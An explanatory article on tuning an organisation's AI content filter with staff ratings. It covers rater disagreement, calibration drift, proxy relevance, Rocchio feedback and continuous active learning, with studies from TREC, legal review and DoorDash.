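# Using staff ratings to tune an organisation's AI content selection: calibration drift and proxy relevance

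## How staff ratings feed back into an AI filter

An AI content filter is software that scores new articles, papers or documents and passes the highest-scoring ones to people. Organisations use such filters when more material arrives than their staff can read. Many also ask staff to rate what they receive, with stars or an accept/reject button, and use those ratings to adjust the scores. The adjusted scores determine what staff see and rate next.

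Items arrive, the filter scores them, a few go to staff to be rated, and the ratings change how the filter scores the next batch. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network, which monitors news in ten languages for outbreaks and other health emergencies, uses this kind of loop. Carter, Stojanovic and de Bruijn (2018), in *Revitalizing the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN)*, describe models that score every incoming document by how similar it is to documents already known to be of high or low relevance. Analysts occasionally comment on the scores as they work, and the developers periodically retrain the models on those comments.

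### The policy institute

Suppose a policy institute has thirty staff, who advise governments on regulating new technologies. It receives about 400 new items each working day, including journal articles, news stories, court rulings and consultation papers. Its filter scores each item between 0 and 1 and shortlists those above a cut-off of 0.7, typically 25 a day. The top ten go to all thirty staff in a morning email, and the other fifteen go on a web page that few people open. Each item in the email has buttons to accept or reject it and a five-star rating scale.

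The institute's underlying goal in selecting content is to base its advice on the best available evidence and to ensure that nobody misses a document that would have changed a recommendation. A rating is only one person's explicit judgement of one item, often made in a few seconds. For example, a dull annex to a regulator's report might get two stars and then overturn a recommendation six months later.

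### From text to a score

Most filters first turn each item into a text embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from the words. Texts about similar things get similar lists. An article on drone licensing and another on rules for unmanned aircraft get similar lists even if they share few words, while a restaurant review gets a very different one.

A classifier uses such a list to sort the item into a class, here "staff would accept this" or "staff would reject this". A simple one multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. To train it, developers feed it items that people have labelled, and a program adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels.

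Scholar Inbox, a free service that sends researchers a daily digest of new papers, trains a separate classifier for each user on that user's thumbs up and thumbs down (Flicke, Angrabeit and colleagues, *Scholar Inbox*, 2025). The system first reduces each paper's title and abstract to 256 numbers. The average user has given 78 thumbs up, which is not much to learn from, so the developers add 5,000 random papers that the user has never interacted with and treat them as presumed rejections. These have less influence as the user supplies real rejections.

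Scholar Inbox then also uses its classifier as a ranker, a trained model that orders items by predicted relevance, to sort the day's papers. Relevance here means how well an item meets a need for information, which depends on the person, the task and the moment as well as the topic.

A large language model learns from large amounts of text to write text in reply. An organisation can instruct it in plain words, so it can score items before anyone has rated any. A model that scores relevance in place of a human rater is called an LLM judge, and the written criteria it applies are its rubric. In *LLM-Assisted News Discovery in High-Volume Information Streams*, Hagar, Silver and colleagues (2025) describe a judge they built for a reporter who covers AI in newsrooms. It scored each possible story lead from 1 to 5, following instructions that named timeliness, impact, controversy and general appeal.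 In a week it processed 89 articles and extracted 274 leads, and a typical daily run cost about 15 cents.

Retrieval fetches candidates from a much larger collection before any closer scoring. Big platforms need it because running their most accurate models on every item would take too much computation. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation* (2026) describes the usual industrial arrangement as a cascade, with retrieval first and ranking later. Engineers compute the embeddings in advance, so retrieval is a quick search for the nearest ones. The institute can score all 400 of its items and needs retrieval only when someone searches its archive.

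The organisation's own filter combines a ranker, which learns from past ratings, with an LLM judge that applies a one-page rubric. Ratings can be used to adjust such a filter in several ways, including retraining the ranker and rewriting the rubric, and small organisations tend to improvise. The Unjournal, which arranges independent evaluations of research, blends AI scores with human ratings where it has them, and calls the weighting ad hoc. It released the first version of its tool with a warning that the AI recommendations were "not yet well-calibrated" and that many were mediocre.

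### Precision and recall

On a hypothetical day, a careful reader with time for all 400 of the institute's items would judge 20 of them relevant. The filter shortlists 25 items, including 15 of those 20. Precision is the share of shortlisted items that are relevant, in this case 15 out of 25, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of relevant items that are shortlisted, in this case 15 out of 20, or 75 per cent. If nine of the ten items in the morning email are relevant, the email has a precision of 90 per cent but a recall of only 45 per cent.

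Moving the cut-off usually improves one figure at the expense of the other. The same day might look like this:

| Cut-off | Items shortlisted | Relevant items among them | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 12 | 10 | 83% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 25 | 15 | 60% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 60 | 19 | 32% | 95% |

Real figures can be worse. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge keeps a bibliography of research on human extinction and the collapse of civilisation. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues report in *Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* that 51 people judged 10,001 publications for it, and that the team trained a classifier on those judgements. At a strict cut-off, precision and recall were both about 50 per cent. At a loose one, recall rose to 96 per cent and precision fell to 24 per cent. Of 2,758 papers that nobody had yet assessed, the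 loose cut-off left people 1,258 to read and the strict one 243. Hagar and colleagues' LLM judge also had precision and recall of 50 per cent when they counted scores of 4 and above as high, but they tested it on only 20 leads and used a model that newer ones have long since overtaken.

CSER's *Machine Learning*, a page for lay readers, advises choosing a setting according to the time available and whether precision or recall matters more. The institute's goal of missing nothing favours recall, but its ten-item email favours precision. Staff ratings are of limited help in making this choice, because a rejected item in the email counts against precision, but nobody rates the five relevant items that never reached the shortlist.

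### Explicit ratings and implicit signals

Stars and accept-or-reject buttons are explicit feedback, which people give deliberately to express a judgement. Implicit feedback is what a system infers from behaviour, such as opening an article, lingering on it or forwarding it. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) describes explicit feedback as clear but scarce and implicit feedback as abundant but noisy, which is the usual contrast. Someone may click by accident, or may not click only because they never saw the item. *Efficient and Effective Tree-based and Neural Learning to Rank* (2023) notes that people are also more likely to click on whatever is at the top of a list.

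Some systems compute staff ratings from what staff do instead of asking for them. The World Health Organization leads a platform on which analysts look for health threats among more than 100,000 articles a day. In *NARPHI*, Sousa, Spagnolo and Stefanovitch built a recommender for it using ratings they computed from analysts' actions: one point for reading a preview, three for flagging an article, five for exporting it to a report, and up to ten for pinning it to a board. The average rating was 1.09, so most ratings record little more than an analyst reading a preview.

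Some users also click on or skip posts deliberately to influence what they are shown next. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025) found this in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, when they interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media platforms. Staff who know that their clicks train the filter could do the same.

Most large platforms rank content mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and viewing time, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The paper came out of a workshop with seven such platforms, five of which also asked users about particular items and built models to predict their answers. These predictions can be weak even with a lot of data. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers.

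A large platform can still collect enough ratings to be useful when few viewers answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou shows a satisfaction question on about 0.5 per cent of video views and gets a response to fewer than 2 per cent of those questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, but a platform with a billion views a day could collect tens of thousands of answers daily. The institute has 300 views a day, from thirty people who each see ten items, and at Kuaishou's rate it would wait more than six weeks for a single rating.

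So the institute has to ask for ratings as part of the job, and even then they cover only a small share of the items. Rating ten items a day covers about 2,500 in a working year, out of 100,000 that arrived. A few keen people may supply most of the ratings. On the health platform, some of the 1,350 users had logged over 100,000 interactions, while others had interacted with only one article. Of the 1.75 million articles in the data, 78 per cent had a single interaction from one person, so there was no second opinion to compare it with.

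Published research helps a small organisation less than you might expect from the amount of it. In *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025) describe building a daily newsletter of Associated Press stories. They had too little data from their own readers to train a model, so they trained one on a public dataset of other people's news reading. It worked well enough to get them started, but it used only headlines and ignored the topic tags that came with their stories. They checked whether readers' stated preferences had the right influence largely by looking at the recommendations, a method they called "taste-testing" and did not find entirely satisfactory.

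Borrowed data fits even less well inside an organisation, where words have local meanings. Huang, Schussheim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers*, give the example of "Juno release date", a search that on the web refers to a film but in an office may mean a project or a colleague's email. They had a large language model invent searches from 1,500 internal documents and grade the results from 0 to 4, then trained a smaller model on the grades. On 923 examples labelled by trained people, the small model matched their labels at least as well as the large one did. For an organisation with a few dozen raters, it looks more promising to have a model produce labels in bulk and use the scarce human ratings to check it. Unlike Kuaishou, the institute can also ask a rater what two stars meant.

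### Two ways the loop goes wrong

Calibration drift happens when, over time, a score or rating stops matching what it should mean. If staff accepted 70 per cent of the items that scored 0.7 in January but only half of the items with that score in September, the score has drifted, whether the cause is the raters, the criteria, the content or the model. One possible source is a change in how strictly people rate. *Key concepts* reports that participants in CSER's project were sometimes too permissive, especially at first, because they did not want to exclude a paper that someone else might value. A newcomer's "relevant" rating could therefore be weaker evidence of relevance than one the same person gives months later.

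Proxy relevance is what the filter learns to predict from ratings when that differs from usefulness for the underlying goal. If the institute's staff give more stars to short, well-written pieces that agree with them, a filter that learns from stars will send more of those, and the regulator's annex will fall below the cut-off. Similarly, Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told Gartry in *Personalised news* that if a platform targets only something like clicks, public-interest stories will probably lose out to more popular ones.

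Neither "calibration drift" nor "proxy relevance" has a settled meaning for this use. The relevant research is scattered across information retrieval (how to find documents), recommender systems, and AI alignment (which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend), but methods do cross between these fields. Li and colleagues at Kuaishou, for example, adapted direct preference optimisation to make use of their few questionnaire answers. This alignment technique trains a language model on pairs of answers in which people preferred one to the other.

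## What a rating measures and how it differs from relevance

When someone at the policy institute gives an article two stars, the filter receives the number and the article's text, but not the reason for the rating. The article may have been off-topic, unhelpful for current work, or badly argued, or the reader may have disliked its conclusion. Each reason calls for a different change to the filter, and nobody can tell from the number which change to make.

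### Four things in one rating

An item is on topic if it concerns a subject that the reader follows, even if it has other faults. It is useful if it helps with a task, such as drafting a consultation response. Its quality is how sound and well made it is. Liking covers both enjoyment and agreement, which are hard to separate because people tend to enjoy reading views they share.

Relevance is mostly about topic and usefulness. Quality and enjoyment are separate matters, but they easily get into a star rating.

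Quality and liking can also differ. Tubefilter's *Netflix Officially Ditches Its Star Ratings* (2017) quotes Todd Yellin, then a Netflix vice-president, on a viewer who would give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, but would watch the Sandler film ten times as often. Yellin took this as a reason to trust what people do over what they say they like. An institute that advises governments might instead trust the ratings over viewing habits, since the documentary is probably closer to what it needs.

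Three items that could turn up in the morning email show how far the four can diverge:

| Item | On topic | Useful | Quality | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tedious annex that changes a recommendation | Yes | Very | Sound | No |
| An excellent article that the reader saw last week | Yes | Not to this reader | High | Yes |
| A flawed study that a minister has just quoted | Yes | Yes, because the institute must answer it | Low | No |

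A reader in a hurry would probably give the excellent article five stars and the other two items one or two stars each, even though the excellent article is the only one of the three the reader didn't need.

An item that one staff member already knows about might still be news to the other 29 people on the list, so the right rating depends on whether staff are rating for themselves or for their colleagues. The food-delivery company DoorDash had a similar problem with searches such as "surprise me with something new". *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Miao and Song, 2026) explains that DoorDash's rubric counted a customer's usual restaurants as relevant because the cuisine matched the customer's profile. DoorDash now marks those restaurants down when the customer wants something new and up when the customer wants to reorder.

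The flawed study may deserve a low rating for its methods, but the filter could then send fewer studies on that question, including sound ones. Even a conscientious rater can only guess at the annex's usefulness, because nobody can know on the morning it arrives that it will matter later.

### Stars against accept or reject

Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down in April 2017. The stars stood for "hated", "didn't like", "liked", "really liked" and "loved", according to Liedtke's *Netflix is looking for a thumbs-up as star ratings fade away* (2017). A viewer who gave a film three stars to mean "average" was therefore telling the system that they liked it.

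In *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs*, Netflix said that many members misunderstood what the stars were for. They were used to shops and review apps, where ratings feed a public average and help other customers, but Netflix used the stars to personalise each member's own suggestions. When it tested thumbs instead, it got three times as many ratings. Five years later it added a third option, a double thumbs-up, because, according to *Double the Thumbs For Even Better Recommendations*, it had learned that feelings "can go beyond a simple like or dislike".

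Confusion about what the ratings are for matters more to the institute than the extra volume, because rating is part of the job there. Staff who think they are recommending reading to colleagues will rate differently from staff who think they are tuning their own email, so the institute should tell them which purpose their ratings serve.

Accept-or-reject ratings don't record how strongly a rater feels. An urgent article that everyone must read gets the same accept as a mildly interesting one. Star ratings keep that difference but are less consistent, especially in the middle grades. A rater choosing a middle grade has two neighbouring grades to rule out, while a rater choosing the top grade has only one. Miao and Song point out that raters also rarely have objective evidence for rating an item "partially relevant" instead of "mostly relevant", so small differences of interpretation change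 the score.

In a large Irish lawsuit, pairs of barristers graded documents as "strongly agree" (that the document was relevant), "agree", "unsure" or "not relevant". *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*, by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, reports that in three categories of about 2,400 documents each, both members of a pair chose the same grade for 66, 81 and 69 per cent of documents. Merging the top two grades and the bottom two would raise those figures to 85, 88 and 79 per cent, partly because two people with fewer options agree more often by chance.

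Merging grades would not have removed the serious disagreements either. In two of the three categories, the most common disagreement was between "agree" and "not relevant", so the barristers disagreed about whether the document mattered at all. In one category, their ratings were at least two grades apart on a fifth of the documents.

An accept-or-reject rating also hides doubt, because a rater who cannot decide still has to choose one. In *Relevance Judgment Convergence Degree*, Zhu, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge web pages from search-result snippets, usually under 30 words long, and let them say they had too little information to decide. The institute's staff often rate from a title and a summary, so a "can't tell" button beside accept and reject would probably be more useful than distinguishing three stars from four.

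### How far competent raters disagree

Even careful, qualified people disagree a great deal when they apply the same criteria to the same documents. Much of the evidence comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams run their search systems on shared document collections and the institute has people judge the results.

Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, compared different assessors' judgements of the same results. If you treat one assessor's judgements as correct and score another's against them like a search system's output, the second assessor gets about 65 per cent for both precision and recall. Cormack and Grossman, in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote Voorhees as calling this the "practical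 upper bound" on a system's performance.

On the day when a careful reader would call 20 of the institute's 400 items relevant, an equally careful colleague might also pick 20, but at the rate of agreement Voorhees found, only 13 would be the same. The filter's shortlist that day had a precision of 60 per cent and a recall of 75 per cent, so it matched the first reader about as well as the colleague would. Raising those figures much further might only mean copying one person's habits. Other groups agree even less. Zhu and colleagues cite an experiment in which three groups of assessors with different levels of expertise overlapped by only about a third.

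Voorhees also found that, despite the disagreement, systems ranked in nearly the same order when she replaced one set of judgements with another. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025), which had two new assessors for each topic re-judge a TREC collection from 2019, again found low agreement and stable rankings. The best systems now do about as well on that collection as the human assessors, so it is no longer much use for distinguishing those systems from humans. With enough ratings, the institute could tell whether a new version of its filter is better than the old one, even though its staff disagree about many individual items.

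Taking more care can reduce disagreement caused by mistakes, but it will not remove honest differences of opinion. In *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, Grossman and Cormack (2012) examined which was more common among lawyers. They used a mock lawsuit from TREC 2009, in which law students and contract lawyers had judged some 49,000 documents against seven requests for evidence. The competing teams appealed 2,976 of those decisions, and the senior lawyers in charge of the requests overturned 89 per cent of those appealed. Grossman and Cormack read a sample of the overturned decisions and asked whether a reasonable person could have decided either way.

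They thought the senior lawyer was clearly right in nearly 90 per cent of cases and clearly wrong in about 5 per cent. Only about 5 per cent were open to argument, although they had expected most to be borderline. In one clear case, a first-round reviewer had accepted a document as evidence about shredding because it contained the phrase "rip it to shreds". One of the arguable documents discussed deleting spare copies of a list, which might or might not count as destroying evidence.

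To show that disagreement does not prove a question is subjective, they also asked eleven legal experts to judge by eye which of 25 letter Ts were taller than they were wide. The experts gave nine different answers, with accuracy from 48 to 96 per cent, although a ruler would have settled every case.

Grossman and Cormack acknowledge that they were not neutral. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the seven requests. She later reviewed ten of her rulings that Cormack had disputed or thought arguable, without seeing her earlier answers, and firmly confirmed only five.

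Both researchers also worked on the Irish study, whose results suggest the opposite. Agreement between paired barristers ranged from 56 to 97 per cent, depending on the category. The pair who agreed 56 per cent of the time had received the same briefing and could confer, and a different pair had reached 89 per cent on the same category. In five of the reviews, solicitors who knew the case well checked a sample, and they disagreed with the barristers about as often as the barristers disagreed with each other. Harbison and colleagues concluded that a "gold standard" of relevance is unlikely to exist.

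These findings may be compatible. Each mock request came with written guidelines and a senior lawyer who had the final say on what they meant, while the Irish categories were often broad or ambiguous. Most disagreement is probably error when criteria are precise, but there may be no right answer when they are vague. The institute's accept button roughly means "relevant to our work", which is closer to the Irish categories.

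People also disagree with their own earlier judgments, partly because their standards change over time. Cormack and Grossman had a Virginia state archivist re-judge 2,798 emails more than two years after he first reviewed them, and he changed his verdict on 901. The emails were not an even sample of the whole collection, so this is not his overall rate of inconsistency, but it is a lot of changes for an expert doing his own job.

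Cormack and Grossman therefore treat a judgement as evidence of relevance, not as the truth. Suppose that 20 of the institute's 400 items are relevant, and that a rater accepts 13 of those and 7 others. An item has a 5 per cent chance of being relevant before anyone rates it, and a 65 per cent chance once this rater accepts it. If a second, equally accurate rater independently accepts it too, the chance rises to about 98 per cent. Real colleagues often share the same misunderstandings, so their second accept is weaker evidence than this.

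The same reasoning explains how a ranker can outperform the people who train it. In one of Cormack and Grossman's simulations, a system that learned from fallible human judgements achieved higher precision and recall than either of two human assessors. Random slips tend to cancel out over many ratings, but a bias that all the raters share remains.

### DoorDash's audit of its human ratings

DoorDash discovered how bad its human ratings were when it trained a ranker on them. Contractors had graded how relevant a restaurant was to a search such as "healthy cheap tacos", on a four-grade scale from 0 to 1. The ranker reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.56, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. AUC is the chance that a ranker scores a randomly chosen relevant item above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, so a perfect ranker scores 1.

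Miao and Song suspected that the human labels were unreliable, so they had an LLM judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, grade the same restaurants for the same searches. Staff from several departments then reviewed 35 cases and decided that the human rating was wrong in 19. Across 6,824 judgements, disagreement between the judge and the human raters was fairly low for clearly relevant restaurants but exceeded 30 per cent for those the raters had called "mostly relevant", "partially relevant" or "irrelevant". The human labels were least reliable near the line between relevant and irrelevant, where a ranker most needs reliable labels.

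Some of the errors were oversights. One rater gave a hotpot restaurant 0 for "keto noodles" without noticing the low-carbohydrate noodles on its menu. Other errors came from words the rubric didn't define, as when raters gave full marks for "healthy vegan" to a restaurant that sold vegan burgers and fries.

Thirty-five cases is a small sample, and if the team picked them because the human and the LLM disagreed, the 19 errors are weak evidence of how often raters are wrong in general. The AUC may also understate how good the ranker was. Miao and Song tested it on labels held back from training, and if those labels had the same faults, even an excellent ranker would have scored badly.

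A more basic objection is that "wrong" here means DoorDash's own staff, often product managers, disagreed with the rater, and their rulings are judgements too. In one case a rater gave a café full marks for "vanilla coffee", although its menu offered only vanilla milk. Miao and Song say the LLM was correct to call the café irrelevant, but the product manager's ruling, which they also list, was full marks. Elsewhere the LLM rejected a restaurant rated 4.69 because the rubric required 4.7 for "top rated", but the app rounds the figure, so customers saw 4.7.

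Product managers have the authority to decide what DoorDash should count as a match, and a consistent ruling is useful even when it is debatable. But their agreement with a new set of labels shows only that the labels follow company policy, not that customers got the dinner they wanted. The institute's research director could likewise define "relevant" for the filter and still be wrong about which documents will matter.

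To address this, DoorDash replaced the one vague question with several yes-or-no questions that raters could answer from the menu. For "healthy cheap tacos", raters now check whether the restaurant sells tacos or something close, has items under $12, and has health-conscious options. Miao and Song say that disagreement between human raters and LLM judges then dropped significantly, though they give no figure.

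More consistent answers are not necessarily better ones. For "cozy date night dinner", one of the new questions is whether the restaurant's average rating is above 4.5. Any two raters will agree on that, but it has little to do with cosiness. Someone also has to decide how much each answer counts towards the final score.

The institute could try the same thing with questions such as these:

- Does the item bear on something we are working on now?
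- Does it contain evidence, a ruling or a deadline that we did not already have?
- Does anyone here need to act on it or answer it?
- Is the reasoning sound?

The tedious annex and the flawed study would do well on the first three questions, and the article the reader saw last week would fail the second. Four questions on each of ten items a day is a lot to ask of busy people, so the institute might ask each person about only one or two items. Swedish Radio has also moved away from a single verdict and uses a three-part rating for its news.

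### Asking about a task

A single question can also improve on "is this relevant?" by naming a task. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of searching Chinese academic abstracts with English queries. Fifteen graduate students and a postdoctoral researcher chose topics in their own fields and judged what the systems found. They had to imagine writing a paper's related-work section and say whether they would read each item in order to cite it.

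The students judged whether each abstract contained any information on the topic and how valuable its most important information was. "Very valuable" meant that they would definitely read the paper, "somewhat valuable" that they would read it if they had time, and "not that valuable" that they did not expect to find anything to cite. An abstract could therefore be on topic and still get the lowest grade for value. On average, the students judged 350 abstracts per topic and found about 8 very valuable and 12 somewhat valuable.

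The wording changes what counts as a good item. A researcher might give a flawed but influential paper two stars for quality, yet say they would definitely read it because the related-work section has to discuss it. Each grade also describes something the rater would do, which is easier to apply consistently than "mostly relevant". Lawrie and colleagues did not ask the same students an ordinary relevance question for comparison, so how much the wording changed their answers is unknown. The task was also imaginary, and people are not always right about what they would read.

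For the institute, the equivalent question might be "Would you read this before advising on the subject?" This question is much closer to the institute's underlying goal than a star rating, and it takes no longer to answer.

Written criteria help only if raters follow them. Harmsen, de Groot and colleagues (2024) looked at how Dutch clinicians chose studies for medical guidelines in *Machine learning to optimize literature screening in medical guideline development*. For each of 14 clinical questions, two clinicians independently screened titles and abstracts against criteria set in advance. Their agreement averaged 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On one question it was slightly below 0.

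The 24 clinicians read 5,021 abstracts and included 339 papers. Research methodologists, who have more experience of this work, excluded 166 of those, or 49 per cent. Another 45 were excluded after a full-text reading, leaving 128. The methodologists told Harmsen and colleagues that clinicians often included papers because the papers were interesting to read, because they did not dare to exclude them, or because they did not know the exact criteria.

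Labels like these, which depart from their intended criteria, are called noisy. Harmsen and colleagues simulated a ranker that learned from each label in turn and put the most promising papers first. They measured how much reading it saved, compared with a random order, by the time it had found 95 per cent of the papers labelled relevant. The saving was 50 per cent with the clinicians' labels, 69 per cent with the methodologists' and 76 per cent with the final selection.

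These figures suggest that the clinicians' choices were harder to predict from the text, which makes sense if many of those choices had nothing to do with the criteria. They don't show how many of the final 128 papers a ranker trained by clinicians would have missed, because each simulation looked for its own set of papers. The institute's staff will also sometimes accept an article for reasons unrelated to their work. A separate button for "interesting, but not for our work" would let them record this without training the filter to find more articles like it.

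## How ratings change what the filter selects

A rating affects what staff see only once software uses it to score new items differently. Developers have four main ways of doing this, the oldest dating from the 1960s and the newest arriving with large language models. They differ in how many ratings they need, how quickly they take effect, and what the filter ends up treating as relevant.

### Moving the query

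A query is a description of what to look for, such as a few words in a search box or a team's standing request for news on a subject. A search system turns the query and each item into lists of numbers, then ranks the items by how closely their lists match the query's.

In a 1966 doctoral thesis at Harvard, J. J. Rocchio proposed a way to improve that list once someone has judged some of the results:

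new query = α × original query + β × accepted average − γ × rejected average

The accepted average is the average of the lists for the items the person accepted, and the rejected average is the same for the rejected ones. The developer chooses the weights α, β and γ. Stanford NLP's *The Rocchio (1971) algorithm* suggests 1, 0.75 and 0.15, so accepted items count five times as much as rejected ones. Accepted items have proved much more informative, perhaps because they tend to share a subject while rejected ones can be about anything.

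Suppose the policy institute has a standing query on drones, and each list has only three numbers, for drones, privacy and product reviews. The original query is (1, 0, 0). The items staff accept average (0.5, 0.8, 0.1), so they are more about privacy than drones. The rejected items average (0.6, 0.1, 0.7), because many are reviews of drones for sale.

| Theme | Original query × 1 | Accepted average × 0.75 | Rejected average × 0.15 | New query |
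|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 1 | 0.375 | 0.09 | 1.285 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.585 |
| Product reviews | 0 | 0.075 | 0.105 | −0.03, set to 0 |

Rocchio's method traditionally replaces negative values with zero, so the new query is (1.285, 0.585, 0). This query gives privacy nearly half as much weight as drones, although nobody had asked for content about privacy.

To score an item, the system multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in the query and adds the results. An article on drones and privacy, with the list (0.5, 0.8, 0), scored 0.5 under the original query and now scores 1.11. A drone buying guide, with the list (0.8, 0, 0.6), has gone from 0.8 to 1.03, so the article now ranks above it. The guide's score rose despite the rejections because it is about drones and the query gives product reviews a weight of zero rather than a negative one. An article on privacy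 alone, which used to score 0, now scores 0.585.

This may be what the staff need, if they are working on the privacy side of drone regulation and never thought to say so. It may also have happened only because one privacy scandal filled the news that week, and the formula produces the same result in either case.

*Dynamic Query Modification for Binary Locality Sensitive Hashing* (2026) also describes repeating the method until the query is personalised to one user, and presents this as an advantage. The result depends heavily on what each round starts from. If the institute's system starts each round from the previous day's query and staff ratings follow the same pattern every day, the query after four days is (2.14, 2.34, 0), and privacy outweighs drones. If the system starts from the original query each time and averages all the ratings so far, the query stays at (1.285, 0.585, 0).

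Salton and Buckley (1990), in *Improving Retrieval Performance by Relevance Feedback*, measured how much a single round of feedback improves search results. They rebuilt each query as if a user had judged its top 15 results. Before testing the new query, they removed those 15 items from the collection, because a query adjusted towards an item will find it again, which does not help a user who has already read it. On five collections of about 1,000 to 12,700 documents, Rocchio's method improved average precision by between 19 and 156 per cent, with a mean of 70 per cent. Ignoring the rejected items gave worse results, as did giving them the same weight as the accepted ones.

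The collection that gained 156 per cent had queries of about 9 terms, and the one that gained 19 per cent had queries of about 28. Salton and Buckley think short queries gain more because they leave more out. If the institute's standing query is already a full page on what its drone team does, ratings will probably add less to it.

*A Systematic Study of Pseudo-Relevance Feedback with LLMs* (2026) shows that researchers still use Rocchio's formula, both on lists of word weights and on text embeddings. With word weights, staff can read the new query and see that the formula has added "privacy". With embeddings, the formula changes the query's numbers but not its text (*LLM-VPRF*, 2025), so staff can't see what changed by reading the query.

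After an update of this kind, "relevant" means close to the original request and to the average of what staff have accepted. Averages work badly for mixed interests: if staff accept items on drones and on medical devices, the average lies between the two, where there may be no useful items, so the institute would need a separate query for each subject.

### Retraining a classifier after each batch

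In a lawsuit, one side may have to hand over nearly every relevant document it holds, so lawyers need a more thorough method than an improved search. Continuous active learning replaces the query with a classifier, which a program retrains after each batch of accept-or-reject decisions. Cormack and Grossman (2015), in *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review*, give a version that needs only one relevant document to begin with:

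1. Find a relevant document, or write a description of one, and label it "relevant".
2. Add 100 random documents from the collection and label them "not relevant" for the time being.
3. Train a classifier on all the labelled documents, then discard the random ones.
4. Show a reviewer the highest-scoring document that nobody has reviewed.
5. Add the reviewer's decision to the training set.
6. Repeat from step 2, making the batch about a tenth larger each time, until the reviewer has found enough relevant documents.

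Most random documents are irrelevant, so the temporary labels are usually right, and a wrong one lasts for only a single round.

Medical researchers use much the same cycle to screen studies. *TiAb Review Plugin* (2026) describes a browser tool that retrains after every decision. The tool can stop after a run of irrelevant papers, or when a statistical test gives, for example, 95 per cent confidence that the reviewer has found 99 per cent of the relevant ones.

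*Evaluation of Machine-Learning Protocols for Technology-Assisted Review in Electronic Discovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2014) compared three ways of choosing which documents reviewers should label. In continuous active learning, reviewers always get the documents the classifier scores highest. In simple active learning, they label the documents the classifier is least certain about until training stops, then read its final ranked list from the top. Simple passive learning is the same except that the training documents are chosen at random.

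The comparison used eight legal review tasks, four from TREC and four from real cases, with collections of 290,000 to 1.1 million documents. It used earlier reviewers' recorded decisions in place of live ones. The table shows how many documents, in thousands, someone would have to read to find 75 per cent of the relevant ones.

| Task | Share of documents relevant | Continuous active | Simple active, best stopping point | Simple passive, best stopping point |
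|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | 0.34% | 6 | 7 | 56 |
| 202 | 1.31% | 11 | 12 | 26 |
| 203 | 0.25% | 6 | 6 | 99 |
| 207 | 1.22% | 11 | 13 | 35 |
| A | 0.36% | 11 | 12 | 85 |
| B | 1.52% | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 0.48% | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| D | 3.92% | 18 | 18 | 37 |

The totals for all eight tasks are about 75,000 documents for continuous active learning, 83,000 for simple active learning and 365,000 for simple passive learning. The last two totals make those methods look better than they would in practice, because they assume that training stopped at the best moment, which nobody would know at the time. On task 201, simple active learning needed 7,000 documents if training stopped after 5,000, but 237,000 if it stopped after 2,000.

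Training on random samples did badly because relevant documents were rare. Cormack and Grossman give the example of a collection of a million emails and 100,000 spreadsheets, with 1 per cent of each relevant. A random sample of 1,100 documents would contain about ten relevant emails but only about one relevant spreadsheet, and quite possibly none. A classifier trained on that sample could mark down all spreadsheets. The institute might have the same trouble with court rulings if they are a small share of what arrives.

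A poor starting set can also make continuous active learning far less efficient. Cormack and Grossman's main experiment began with 1,000 documents from a keyword search. When they began task 203 with 1,000 random documents instead, only two were relevant, and the number of documents that needed to be read rose from 6,000 to 637,000, most of the collection.

The gap between active and random selection is too large to be easily explained by Cormack's part in developing the continuous method, or by the use of simulated reviewers, which, unlike real people, always gave the same answer for a given document. Cormack and Grossman expect the gap to narrow where relevant documents are more common. At the institute, 5 per cent of documents are relevant, slightly more than in any of the eight tasks.

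A more important difference is that the institute's email gives people less chance to correct a biased classifier than a legal review does. Defenders of random selection worry that hand-picked starting documents will bias the classifier, and Cormack and Grossman reply that such a bias is hard to imagine lasting through the continuous process. They are probably right about lawsuits, because reviewers exhaust the easy documents and go on to the harder ones. At the institute, however, new items arrive each morning, the ten most like past favourites go into the email, and the rest get no ratings that might correct the classifier.

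Scholar Inbox partly addresses this for new users. Flicke and colleagues explain that during account setup, the site shows users papers that score near or above the line between acceptance and rejection, and retrains its classifier after each rating. A rating on a borderline paper usually gives the classifier more information than another positive rating on a paper the user was clearly going to like.

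With continuous active learning, "relevant" comes to mean whatever separates accepted items from rejected ones. The original request is one training example among many, so its influence shrinks as ratings accumulate, whereas Rocchio's formula always gives the original query some weight. If the institute's staff accept court rulings on drones and reject drone advertisements, words such as "appeal" and "tribunal" will gain weight, and a ruling about a parking fine may start to score well.

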